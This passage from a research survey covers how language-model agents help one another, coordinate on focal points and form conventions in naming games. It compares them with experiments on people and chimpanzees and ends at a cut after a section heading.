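Nobody appears to have repeated the zero-cost experiment with models from 2026. The closest substitute is an experiment by Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which mostly concerns costly help but includes cases where the cost is exactly zero. An agent can either answer an easy question, for a reward of 0.35, or look up a safety fact that its partner needs. Looking up the fact costs *k* and makes the team succeed, which earns the agent a share α of a prize worth 1. Helping therefore changes the agent's payoff by

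α − 0.35 − *k*.

With a cost of 0.10 and a share of 45%, the change is zero, while the partner's share of the prize is 0.55. The agent is then in the position of the indifferent helper. Malenfant tested each model on 405 such break-even decisions, and on as many where helping lowered or raised the agent's payoff by 0.05.

| Model | Helping costs 0.05 | Break-even | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
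| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

All three models followed their own payoff closely on either side of the break-even point, but at that point they ranged from almost never helping to always helping. This would be expected if payoffs don't favor either choice there and something else about the model determines what it does. It also suggests that a tiny incentive would be enough to get such models to help. However, the agents had an explicit private payoff, so Nemotron's refusals don't show that it would disobey an instruction to maximize the group's revenue.

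With a scripted partner, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. When two copies of Fable 5 played the full game together, they looked up the fact in only 55.6% of cases even when the lookup was free, and the team never succeeded. In the full game, a helper still gives up its chance at the easy reward. A model's willingness to help in an isolated choice is therefore a poor guide to how well a team of its copies will do.

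Whether an agent helps can also depend on who the recipient is. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) compared how considerately five models treated other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate, and was more considerate when helping meant giving up less. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both favoured models of their own family. Yadav and colleagues ran all ten agents on the same model, so their results may overstate how much agents would share in teams of different models.

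### People who decline to help for free

People also withhold free help, and economists have studied their motives in more detail. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002), participants in Berkeley received $4 either way and chose whether an anonymous other person got $4 or $7.50. Of 26 people, 31% chose $4 and so declined to give the other person an extra $3.50. Their choice had none of the hidden disadvantages that sharing knowledge in a firm can have.

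Charness and Rabin describe such preferences with a formula that extends the weighting between selfishness and altruism. A person values an outcome at *w* times the other's payoff plus (1 − *w*) times their own, where *w* is ρ when the person is ahead and σ when they are behind. In the Berkeley game, an outcome of $4 each has a value of 4. Helping leaves the person behind, so its value is 7.5σ + 4(1 − σ) = 4 + 3.5σ. The person therefore helps if σ is positive, refuses if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero.

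| Motive | ρ (when ahead) | σ (when behind) | Free help that leaves the other behind | Free help that puts the other ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for both | positive | positive | gives | gives |
| Inequality aversion | positive | negative | gives | withholds |
| Rivalry | negative | negative | withholds | withholds |
| Indifference | zero | zero | either | either |

The Berkeley game can't distinguish inequality aversion from rivalry, because helping always puts the other person ahead. In experiments by Gary Charness and Brit Grosskopf, which Charness and Rabin report, participants had 600 pesetas and could raise another person's payoff for free. About 33% declined to raise it from 600 to 900, and about 11% declined to raise it from 400 to 600, which would make the two equal. The difference suggests that roughly a third of those who refuse are rivals, who want to stay ahead, and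 that the rest dislike inequality. From their own data, Charness and Rabin attribute about 70% of choices without a personal stake to concern for everyone's payoff, 20% to inequality aversion and 10% to rivalry.

Most people who refuse to help have only a weak motive for refusing. In another of the experiments with Grosskopf, participants could choose 600 pesetas each, or 625 for themselves and 1,200 for the other person. Only 12% chose equality when it cost them 25 pesetas (about 18 cents), compared with about 33% when neither choice cost them anything.

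The other player's earlier behavior also matters. In one version of the game, the other player first gave up a guaranteed 750 units, which would have left the participant with nothing, to let the participant choose. Refusals fell to 6%. When the other player had instead passed up an equal split of 550 each, 33% refused, about the same share as when there was no prior move. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more people to punish selfishness when punishment was free. The groups were small, between 26 and 36 people, and the baseline came from a different city, though a similar game gave nearly the same baseline in the second city.

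### Chimpanzees and the test for indifference

A test for indifference needs a comparison in which no one else is there to benefit. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let 18 chimpanzees choose between getting food only for themselves and getting the same food while also delivering food to the neighbouring enclosure. If chimpanzees cared about their neighbours, they would choose the second option more often when that enclosure was occupied than when it was empty.

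A neighbour's presence made little difference to how often chimpanzees chose an option that could feed them both. Seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose it 58% of the time with a neighbour present and 56% of the time alone, and 11 in Texas chose it 48% of the time in both cases. The position of the food made more difference. In Louisiana the odds of choosing this option were 95% higher when it was on the right, and in Texas they were 56% higher when it was on the upper tray. The Texas chimpanzees weren't choosing carelessly, since in trials where only one option fed them they picked it more than 90% of the time.

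Finding no difference in one set-up doesn't prove that chimpanzees are indifferent in general, and later results conflict. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2018), mothers and their offspring chose the mutually beneficial option 79% of the time, though kinship may explain this. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees released a box as readily when this blocked a partner's access to food as when it helped, so some apparent help may be a by-product of the task. House, Silk and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, note that methods and results vary greatly between studies. According to a 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, chimpanzees and seven-year-old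 children helped more after others had helped them, while human adults helped unconditionally.

Researchers could usefully make this comparison in language models by measuring how often an agent posts a piece of information when a teammate needs it and when nobody does. They could also change irrelevant details, such as the order of available actions in the prompt. If such details affect sharing more than a teammate's need does, the agent is probably indifferent.

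### What each motive implies for design

If an agent is indifferent to whether it helps, almost anything that favors helping should be enough, such as a clear instruction to send what others ask for, a small bonus, or a default of sharing. But designers can't count on the agent to keep helping once helping has even a slight cost, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra illustrate.

An inequality-averse agent would help teammates who have earned less than it has and withhold help from those who have earned more. This pattern could show up in the simulated company's logs, but Yadav and colleagues report response rates only for each model as a whole. Hiding individual revenues should make such an agent more willing to help, and so should giving everyone an equal share of the total, because then no one can earn more than anyone else.

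A bonus can be too small to overcome rivalry. Suppose an agent is behind a teammate and holds the last piece that the teammate needs. Sending it earns the agent $1,000 and the teammate $10,000. By Charness and Rabin's formula, this changes the value of the outcome by 1,000(1 − σ) + 10,000σ = 1,000 + 9,000σ, which is positive only if σ is above −1/9. The bonus would therefore persuade an indifferent agent or a mild rival, but not a strong one. o3 nearly tripled its output for this bonus, which suggests that rivalry was not its main motive. Strong rivalry in some situations could still be part of the reason it stopped at half the ceiling.

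If a team of ten shared revenue equally, each agent would get $1,000 for every task anyone completed. This is the same amount as the bonus, but it rewards finished work rather than the number of pieces sent. It also pays agents for submitting their own tasks and asking for what they need, though each would keep only a tenth of what its own tasks earn. Yadav and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would turn their game into one with a common interest, so any remaining failures would be due to misunderstanding, overload or poor strategy.

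## Choosing the same option without communicating

Players who share a goal but cannot talk can both choose an option that stands out, instead of picking at random, if each can tell that it will stand out to the other as well. A focal point is an option that people or agents converge on for this reason, although the payoffs do not favour it.

### Schelling's puzzles

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gave an informal sample of people a series of puzzles in which they won only if their answers matched.

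| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads (36 of 42 people) |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner (24 of 41) |
| Write any positive number | 1 (two-fifths) |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 (12 of 41) |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 (36 of 41) |
| Choose a place to meet a stranger in New York | Grand Central Station (more than half) |
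| Choose a time for that meeting | Noon (nearly everyone) |

These answers are better than the alternatives only because other people also give them. Schelling thought that finding such an answer "may depend on imagination more than on logic", and that what stands out depends on the time, the place and the people. Grand Central Station is an example. Schelling was teaching at Yale when he first asked the question, and many of the people he asked were students. He recalled in Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) that most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. By 2005 his students almost never gave that answer.

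A focal point also has to be unique. In one of Schelling's puzzles, people had to choose a meeting place on a map with many crossroads and a single house. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. Even if houses are more noticeable than crossroads, two people who each pick one of three similar houses at random will meet only a third of the time.

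Many theorists have found this account suggestive but too loose to be a theory. *Finding the key*, a later reconstruction of the account, argues that it soundly explains how rational players coordinate, although the explanation is pragmatic and nobody could deduce it from the rules of the game.

### Measuring how often people match

To compare groups, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* people play and *m* of them choose a given option, the index is the sum over all options of

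*m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten people choose among three options and split 6, 3 and 1. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4, so two people picked at random from the group match 40% of the time. Because matching by luck is easier with fewer options, researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, which gives a normalized index of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 here. Random choice gives 1 on average, and perfect agreement gives the number of options, which is 3 here.

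By this measure, two of Schelling's respondents would match on heads or tails 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the grid, the 24 people who ticked the upper left corner are enough to bring the index to at least 0.34, over five times the 1/16 expected from random ticks.

People may choose the same option because they like the same things, even if they aren't trying to coordinate. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) therefore compared what people choose freely with what they choose to match a partner. People tended to choose 1 when they had to name the same whole number as a partner, but 1 was not the most common answer when they could name any number they liked. So at least some people must set aside the first number that comes to mind and look for one their partner would also choose.

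### Two explanations of how people do it

One explanation, level-k reasoning, assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player doesn't think about the partner and picks either a random option or the most noticeable one. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 partner, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but its players expect a mixture of all the lower levels.

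The other explanation is team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and then does their own part in it. They don't first predict what the partner will do, a step that makes ordinary reasoning circular because the partner is also trying to predict them.

Both explanations explain why players choose high in Hi-Lo, where matching on high gives each player 2 and matching on low gives each 1. A team reasoner chooses high because high-high is the best combination. A level-1 player, who treats the partner's choice as a coin toss, also chooses high, and so do players at all higher levels. The second argument fails for perfectly rational players, but it is consistent here because each player believes the partner thinks less deeply.

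Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can predict different choices if a level-0 player chooses what catches the eye. Suppose low appears in bright red and a level-0 player chooses it with probability *q*. A level-1 player expects 2(1 − *q*) from high and *q* from low, so low is better if *q* is above 2/3. Every higher level would then choose low, while a team reasoner would still choose high.

When all matches give the same payoff, team reasoners need to describe the options in a way that makes one combination better. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) give the example of choosing among Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. If the players see these as one ordinary brand and three luxury brands, "choose the ordinary brand" always produces a match, whereas "choose a luxury brand" does so only a third of the time. Most people who try to match choose Ford. People will even accept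 a lower payoff to choose a unique option. When offered one option worth 9 and three worth 10, with nothing to tell the three apart, they most often choose the 9. Aiming for a 10 would earn them 10/3 on average.

Level-k reasoning also predicts Ford if a level-0 player picks at random between "ordinary" and "luxury". A level-1 player then matches half the time by choosing Ford, but only a sixth of the time by choosing a particular luxury brand. Bardsley and Ule point out that two research groups had observed much the same behaviour, with people converging on the one segment of a disc that shading made unique. One group took this as evidence of team reasoning and the other took it as evidence of a level-k theory. With only two options, such as heads and tails, neither team reasoning nor random level-0 play favours either one, so people must rely on which one stands out more.

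In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the version of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players choose what catches the eye. In experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, they gave participants the same lists of options and asked some to pick any option, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to pick the same option as a partner. If people coordinate by predicting what an unreflective partner would pick, those trying to coordinate should choose the same options as those guessing.

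The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The average scores may explain the difference. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) lists normalized indices of 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating in Amsterdam, and 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18 in Nottingham. People in Amsterdam coordinated much better than they guessed, so they must have been doing something other than predicting one another's picks. People in Nottingham coordinated only slightly better than they guessed.

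Bardsley and Ule then tested team reasoning against the version with random level-0 players. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger number. Against a random partner, choosing 2 or 3 loses the least on average (5.2), while choosing 10 loses 8. The team does best if both choose 10. The results were consistent with team reasoning being the most common behaviour and inconsistent with players responding to a random partner, although some players followed neither theory. When the researchers made the task harder to work out, a few players did seem to choose as if their partner were random.

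Level-k reasoning could still explain the choice of 10, which is also the largest number on the list. It would be the best choice for anyone who thinks an unreflective partner would choose it at least half the time. The two experiments from 2010 had conflicting results, so people probably use different methods in different situations.

### When the players' payoffs differ slightly

Schelling believed that focal points could also settle mild conflicts. He changed the coin puzzle so that player A got $3 and player B $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Of 22 people in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's still said heads. A random pair would match 58% of the time, less than the 75% in the original puzzle but better than chance.

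Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that focal points are much more fragile, and that even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs could make coordination fail on a large scale. Level-k reasoning suggests how a few cents could have this effect. Suppose that matching on heads pays A $5.10 and B $5, and matching on tails pays A $5 and B $5.10. Level-0 players favor the option that pays them more, so A says heads, B says tails, and they fail to match. Level-1 players expect the other to do this and try to match, so A says tails, B says heads, and they fail again. The small difference gives each player a reason to think about the other's preference instead of following the label that both would otherwise have chosen.

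But conflict doesn't always destroy a focal point. Aharon and colleagues used an existing game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. An obvious solution is to give each disk to whoever is closer. Over ten games, pairs of people earned a combined 51 points out of a possible 104, whereas two players who claimed everything would have lost 42 between them. When OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B replaced one of the people, the total rose to about 61 because the model contested fewer disks.

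### Rules for finding a focal point

A program has no memories of New York, so it needs an explicit way to find the option that stands out. Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster proposed criteria for this in 2000. Aharon and colleagues describe four:

- Uniqueness: the option is the only one with some property.
- Uniqueness complement: the option is the only one without some property.
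- Centrality: the option is a central point around which the others are symmetric.
- Extremeness: the option has the largest or smallest value of some feature.

An agent can check every option against these criteria and choose one that satisfies them. Two agents will reliably agree only if they consider the same properties and rank the criteria the same way. One of the Nottingham questions, for example, offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. The first and last are the extremes, 1980 is in the middle, and 1979 is the only prime number. The year 2000 also stands apart because the other four are consecutive. The criteria give a reason to choose any year except 1981, which was the most popular choice when people could pick freely. Aharon and colleagues suggest a link to events in Nottingham, but many participants may also have been born around that year.

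### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 30 times in each of three random orders. The table shows normalized indices for three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The last two columns show the results with a prompt about local culture.

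| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam: guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam: coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham: pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham: guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham: coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

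With the ordinary prompt, models from one family matched one another about as often as people did, or more often. The researchers also pooled Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, which is closer to a team whose agents come from different developers. The pooled models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham at guessing and coordinating.

The models' largest lead over people was in picking, where nobody was trying to match. This reflects a lack of variety more than skill, because repeated runs of one model tend to give the same answer, while people's tastes differ. A better sign of skill is how much the score rises when the instruction changes from picking to coordinating. In Nottingham it rose by 0.98 for people, 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

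The small number of orders may also have raised the models' scores. If a model always chooses the first of five options, and each of the three orders begins with a different option, its 90 answers split evenly among three options. This gives a normalized index of 1.6, even though the model's choices depend only on position. If two of the orders begin with the same option, the index is 2.8.

### Where the models fell behind people

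The largest gaps between people and models came from three questions in Nottingham. One offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who tried to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models almost always chose whichever place was listed first, and the order varied. The third asked participants to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. People agreed on money, with an index of 4.33 out of 5, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

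Aharon and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to culture, since the models have learned about Saturday nights only from text. But the ordinary prompt described each model's partner as "another LLM", so a model had to match the choices of other models, not necessarily the preferences of people in Nottingham, and it failed to do that.

The culture prompt told the models that they were from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that their partner was a person from the same city, and that they should choose what both would like. With this prompt, models almost always chose Saturday night, and their index on that question rose to 4.74. On average, both families then did better than people on every task. The prompt changed the partner, the place and the basis for choosing at the same time, so it isn't clear which change helped, and any of them might have, because every model received the same hint.

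The earlier prompt did not help with the list of places. A different prompt, which recommended choosing an option "entirely different from the others", led the models to choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. Their index was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a person and a model would usually still have failed to match. On the question about prizes, the same prompt led models to converge on winning nothing, which also differed from the other options.

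For teams that include people, a more relevant test is how a mixed group performs. Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B and compared the resulting index with the index for people alone. When the task was to coordinate, adding the model's answers lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49. It therefore removed most of the drop in Amsterdam but less than half of it in Nottingham, even though models with this prompt matched one another better than people did.

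### Why more reasoning did not help

Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss models did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. Aharon and colleagues read the logs and found that GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the shuffled list.

Longer reasoning can also uncover too many reasons. With the culture prompt and high effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league that year, but a partner would have to think of that reason too. A longer search makes an agent more likely to find the answer to a problem with only one correct answer, but in a pure coordination game it may turn up an argument for a different option each time, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between those arguments.

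These findings come mainly from open-weight models, whose full reasoning the researchers could inspect. They also tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but they show those scores in a single chart without analysing them, so it is uncertain whether the same explanations hold for newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 for 25 models, with no consistent difference between developers. But most of the games used to measure those rates involve some conflict, and two models can coordinate equally well with their own copies while favouring different options.

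### Making one option stand out

A designer who can't let agents communicate can still make an option stand out, for example by suggesting it. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players had to choose the same one of five letters without knowing each other's prizes. One player proposed the letter R, and a referee then stopped all communication. Eight of the nine people who had received the proposal chose R, although it was worth only $2 to them and another letter was worth $5. In a dispute over the reward for finding $16, a mediator suggested $5 to both sides and left. All 15 people followed the suggestion. No one had agreed to anything in either case, but there was only one proposal and both sides knew of it. Naming a default option in every agent's instructions could work the same way, provided each agent knows the others have received it too.

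Agents should also see the options in the same form. The models' habit of choosing the first item caused mismatches only because the order varied. If every agent sees the same list in the same order, the habit produces a match every time. Where the designer can't control the order, one option should have a distinguishing feature that doesn't depend on it, such as being the only one labeled "default". No other option should stand out, because if the list also has a cheapest option and a newest option, agents may choose different ones.

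Running all agents on the same model makes them more likely to notice the same things. This is a disadvantage when they need to choose differently, as when Anthropic's agents gave their branches the same name.

Designers can test whether an option stands out by asking each agent to choose separately, many times and with the options in different orders. They should count matches between different kinds of agents as well as within each kind. Suppose one model chooses Florida 90% of the time and Ontario 10%, while another does the reverse. Two copies of either model match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. One copy of each matches only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose by tossing a coin.

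## How groups settle on conventions and divide tasks

Players who meet only once have to rely on what stands out, but players who face the same problem repeatedly can also go by what they did before. If Ann and Bob both chose left yesterday, each has a reason to choose left today. A convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem that people keep following because they expect everyone else to follow it. Some conventions have everyone do the same thing, such as driving on the right. Others give people different roles, which makes them useful for dividing work.

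### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of conventions in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both lines were busy, and if both waited, nobody called. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller rings back, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

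On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- almost everyone follows it;
- almost everyone expects the others to follow it;
- the members have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- they prefer each further person to follow it, provided that almost everyone else does;
- they would feel the same way about some alternative regularity if almost everyone followed that one instead;
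- all of this is common knowledge in the group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eating and sleeping are universal but are not conventions. They fail the condition about alternatives, since people would eat and sleep no matter what others did. A convention does not have to be good to meet the conditions in the list. In Hi-Lo, for example, a group that always chooses low can meet all of them.

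Common knowledge is the most demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. AI agents may share a regularity without having common knowledge of it, and may not even know that they belong to a group.

### Two players who learn from a match

Lewis thought that a convention could start from an agreement, a focal point or a precedent. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences can best create a precedent. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly try to match on one of two options, but the options have no shared labels, so they can't both follow a rule such as "choose left". After each round, they learn whether they matched. Each should choose at random until they match, and then repeat the choice that worked.

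They match with probability 1/2 in each round. If *E* is the average number of rounds up to and including the first match, then *E* = 1 + *E*/2, because they always play one round and half the time have to start again. So *E* = 2, and they fail once on average before they coordinate for good.

The randomness is essential. If Ann chose left and Bob chose right, and both follow the rule "switch after a failure", they will swap places forever. If both follow the rule "stay after a failure", they will remain on different sides forever.

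Matching is easier with three options than with two. The two players match in the first round a third of the time. If they don't, exactly one option is left that neither chose, and both can choose it next. On average they need 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds.

However, past play helps players coordinate only if they draw the same lesson from it. After matching on left, Ann and Bob would match again if both repeated left, but also if both switched to right or both alternated from then on. The payoffs alone don't favour repeating over alternating, but repeating is simpler, so it is probably a focal point among rules. Goyal and Janssen examined Haller and Crawford's work to see how far learning by perfectly rational players can ensure coordination.

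### Why a population need not settle on the best convention

In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young published a model of how conventions arise in a population whose members have short memories and make mistakes. In each round, randomly chosen players each look at a random sample of recent plays, assume their partner will behave like the people in the sample, and choose the best reply. Occasionally a player chooses at random instead.

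If players never make mistakes, the population eventually reaches a convention and stays there, because old plays drop out of memory and a lucky run of matches can erase every trace of the alternative. No convention is permanent once players sometimes make mistakes, since enough mistakes close together can persuade others to switch. If mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the long run in the convention that takes the most mistakes to leave.

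Suppose each player samples ten plays. In Hi-Lo, high is the better choice if more than a third of the sampled plays were high. In the Stag Hunt, if a share *p* of the sampled plays were stag, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 9*p* and chasing a hare has one of 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*. The stag is therefore better only if *p* is above 7/8.

| Game | Mistakes needed to leave the better convention | Mistakes needed to leave the worse convention |
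|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The population therefore tends toward high in Hi-Lo but toward hare in the Stag Hunt, where everyone ends up with 7 instead of 9. The outcomes differ because players who fail to match in Hi-Lo both get nothing, while in the Stag Hunt only the stag hunter does. The hare hunter still gets 8, so a little doubt about the other player's choice is enough to make people give up the stag.

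On this account, pure coordination looks likely to succeed in the long run, but it can take a very long time. If players in a low-choosing population choose high by mistake 1% of the time, only about one sample in 500,000 contains the four high choices needed to make a player switch. A team of agents would probably finish its project before its convention changed.

### Conventions among language models

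Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents develop conventions without anyone in charge. They used the naming game, which had already been used to study conventions among people. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each names one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and the program shuffles the list of letters every time. The prompt doesn't mention a group, and no reward depends on the group agreeing.

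All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by about round 15. A round gives each agent at least one interaction on average. Groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached consensus.

When choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time, as Haller and Crawford recommend. After a failure, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time instead of choosing at random. Switching makes sense if the next partner is likely to resemble the last one. But if two of these agents only met each other, a first mismatch would lead to a second about 95% of the time, because both would usually switch.

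Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents chose M first 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. The bias appeared in how they reacted to past interactions. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next in only 45.1%. By the third interaction M's share had risen to about 56%, and from then on agents were more likely to meet M in successful interactions, which reinforced it. A developer who tests only a single agent's first choice would miss this bias.

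Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In earlier experiments with people, it took about 25% of the group. Among language models, it took from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. At the low end, one such agent among 48 was enough in a group running on Llama 3. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. If an established convention is this fragile, one faulty or hostile agent could change how a whole team works.

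### Whether the models already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents may have reproduced research from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognized it as a coordination game and knew that it is best to repeat a successful move. They also objected that the simulation's code limits an agent to the last word that matched, which would make repeating it trivial.

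Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that sticking to the first successful letter works for a pair but not for a group, because different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing the game also isn't enough to predict which letter will win or to explain why a few stubborn agents can overturn a consensus.

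The reply is convincing about these group effects, though it doesn't rule out that texts about such games taught the agents the habit of repeating a success. That would matter to someone using the experiment to study how human conventions arise, but much less to a developer who only wants to know whether agents will converge.

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, and the models always said one partner. The agents therefore lacked the common knowledge that Lewis requires for a convention, although their behaviour looked like one from outside.

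In a partial replication of the naming game, some of the agreement arose simply because all the agents saw the same list of names in the same order and picked the first one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention, and for the five with full records, the first twenty interactions were all matches.

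Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Those five models still converged, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. A sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. A simple mathematical model of the naming game, whose agents have no preference among names, takes a median of 2,076 interactions. So the language models adjusted to one another, but they started with a strong shared preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a name's position in the list can't explain their results.

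Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Bin Tareaf described the agents' personality in a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Telling Llama 3.1 8B agents to be self-interested raised their share from zero to 100%. These are weak models by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

### Larger groups are more predictable

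In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the naming game with 11 pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. With two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 histories. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, which let them simulate thousands of agents without running the models again.

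Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the individual agents had almost identical preferences.

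The outcome became more certain as groups grew. Choosing between "White" and "African", GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group they cancel out, and a slight bias in how agents react to their history decides it instead. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tests with ten agents therefore may not predict how a thousand will behave.

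This predictability raises doubt about whether the results are conventions in Lewis's sense, which requires an alternative that the group would also have kept using. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the naming-game results meet a condition like this only weakly, because the models' bias restricts which name can win. In some of Flint and colleagues' cases, the losing word would also have been stable once everyone used it, but large groups starting from scratch never settled on it. Those cases meet Lewis's condition about alternatives, even if an observer could have predicted the winner.

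When a group mixes models, their relative strength can also help predict which convention wins. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games between models of the same family, across seven families, in which the stronger model's convention took over. The paper's proposed explanation is that larger models stick more firmly to the majority choice in their memory. Sticking firmly to a choice is useful influence when any choice will do, but it is not evidence that the choice is a good one.

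### When agents must choose differently

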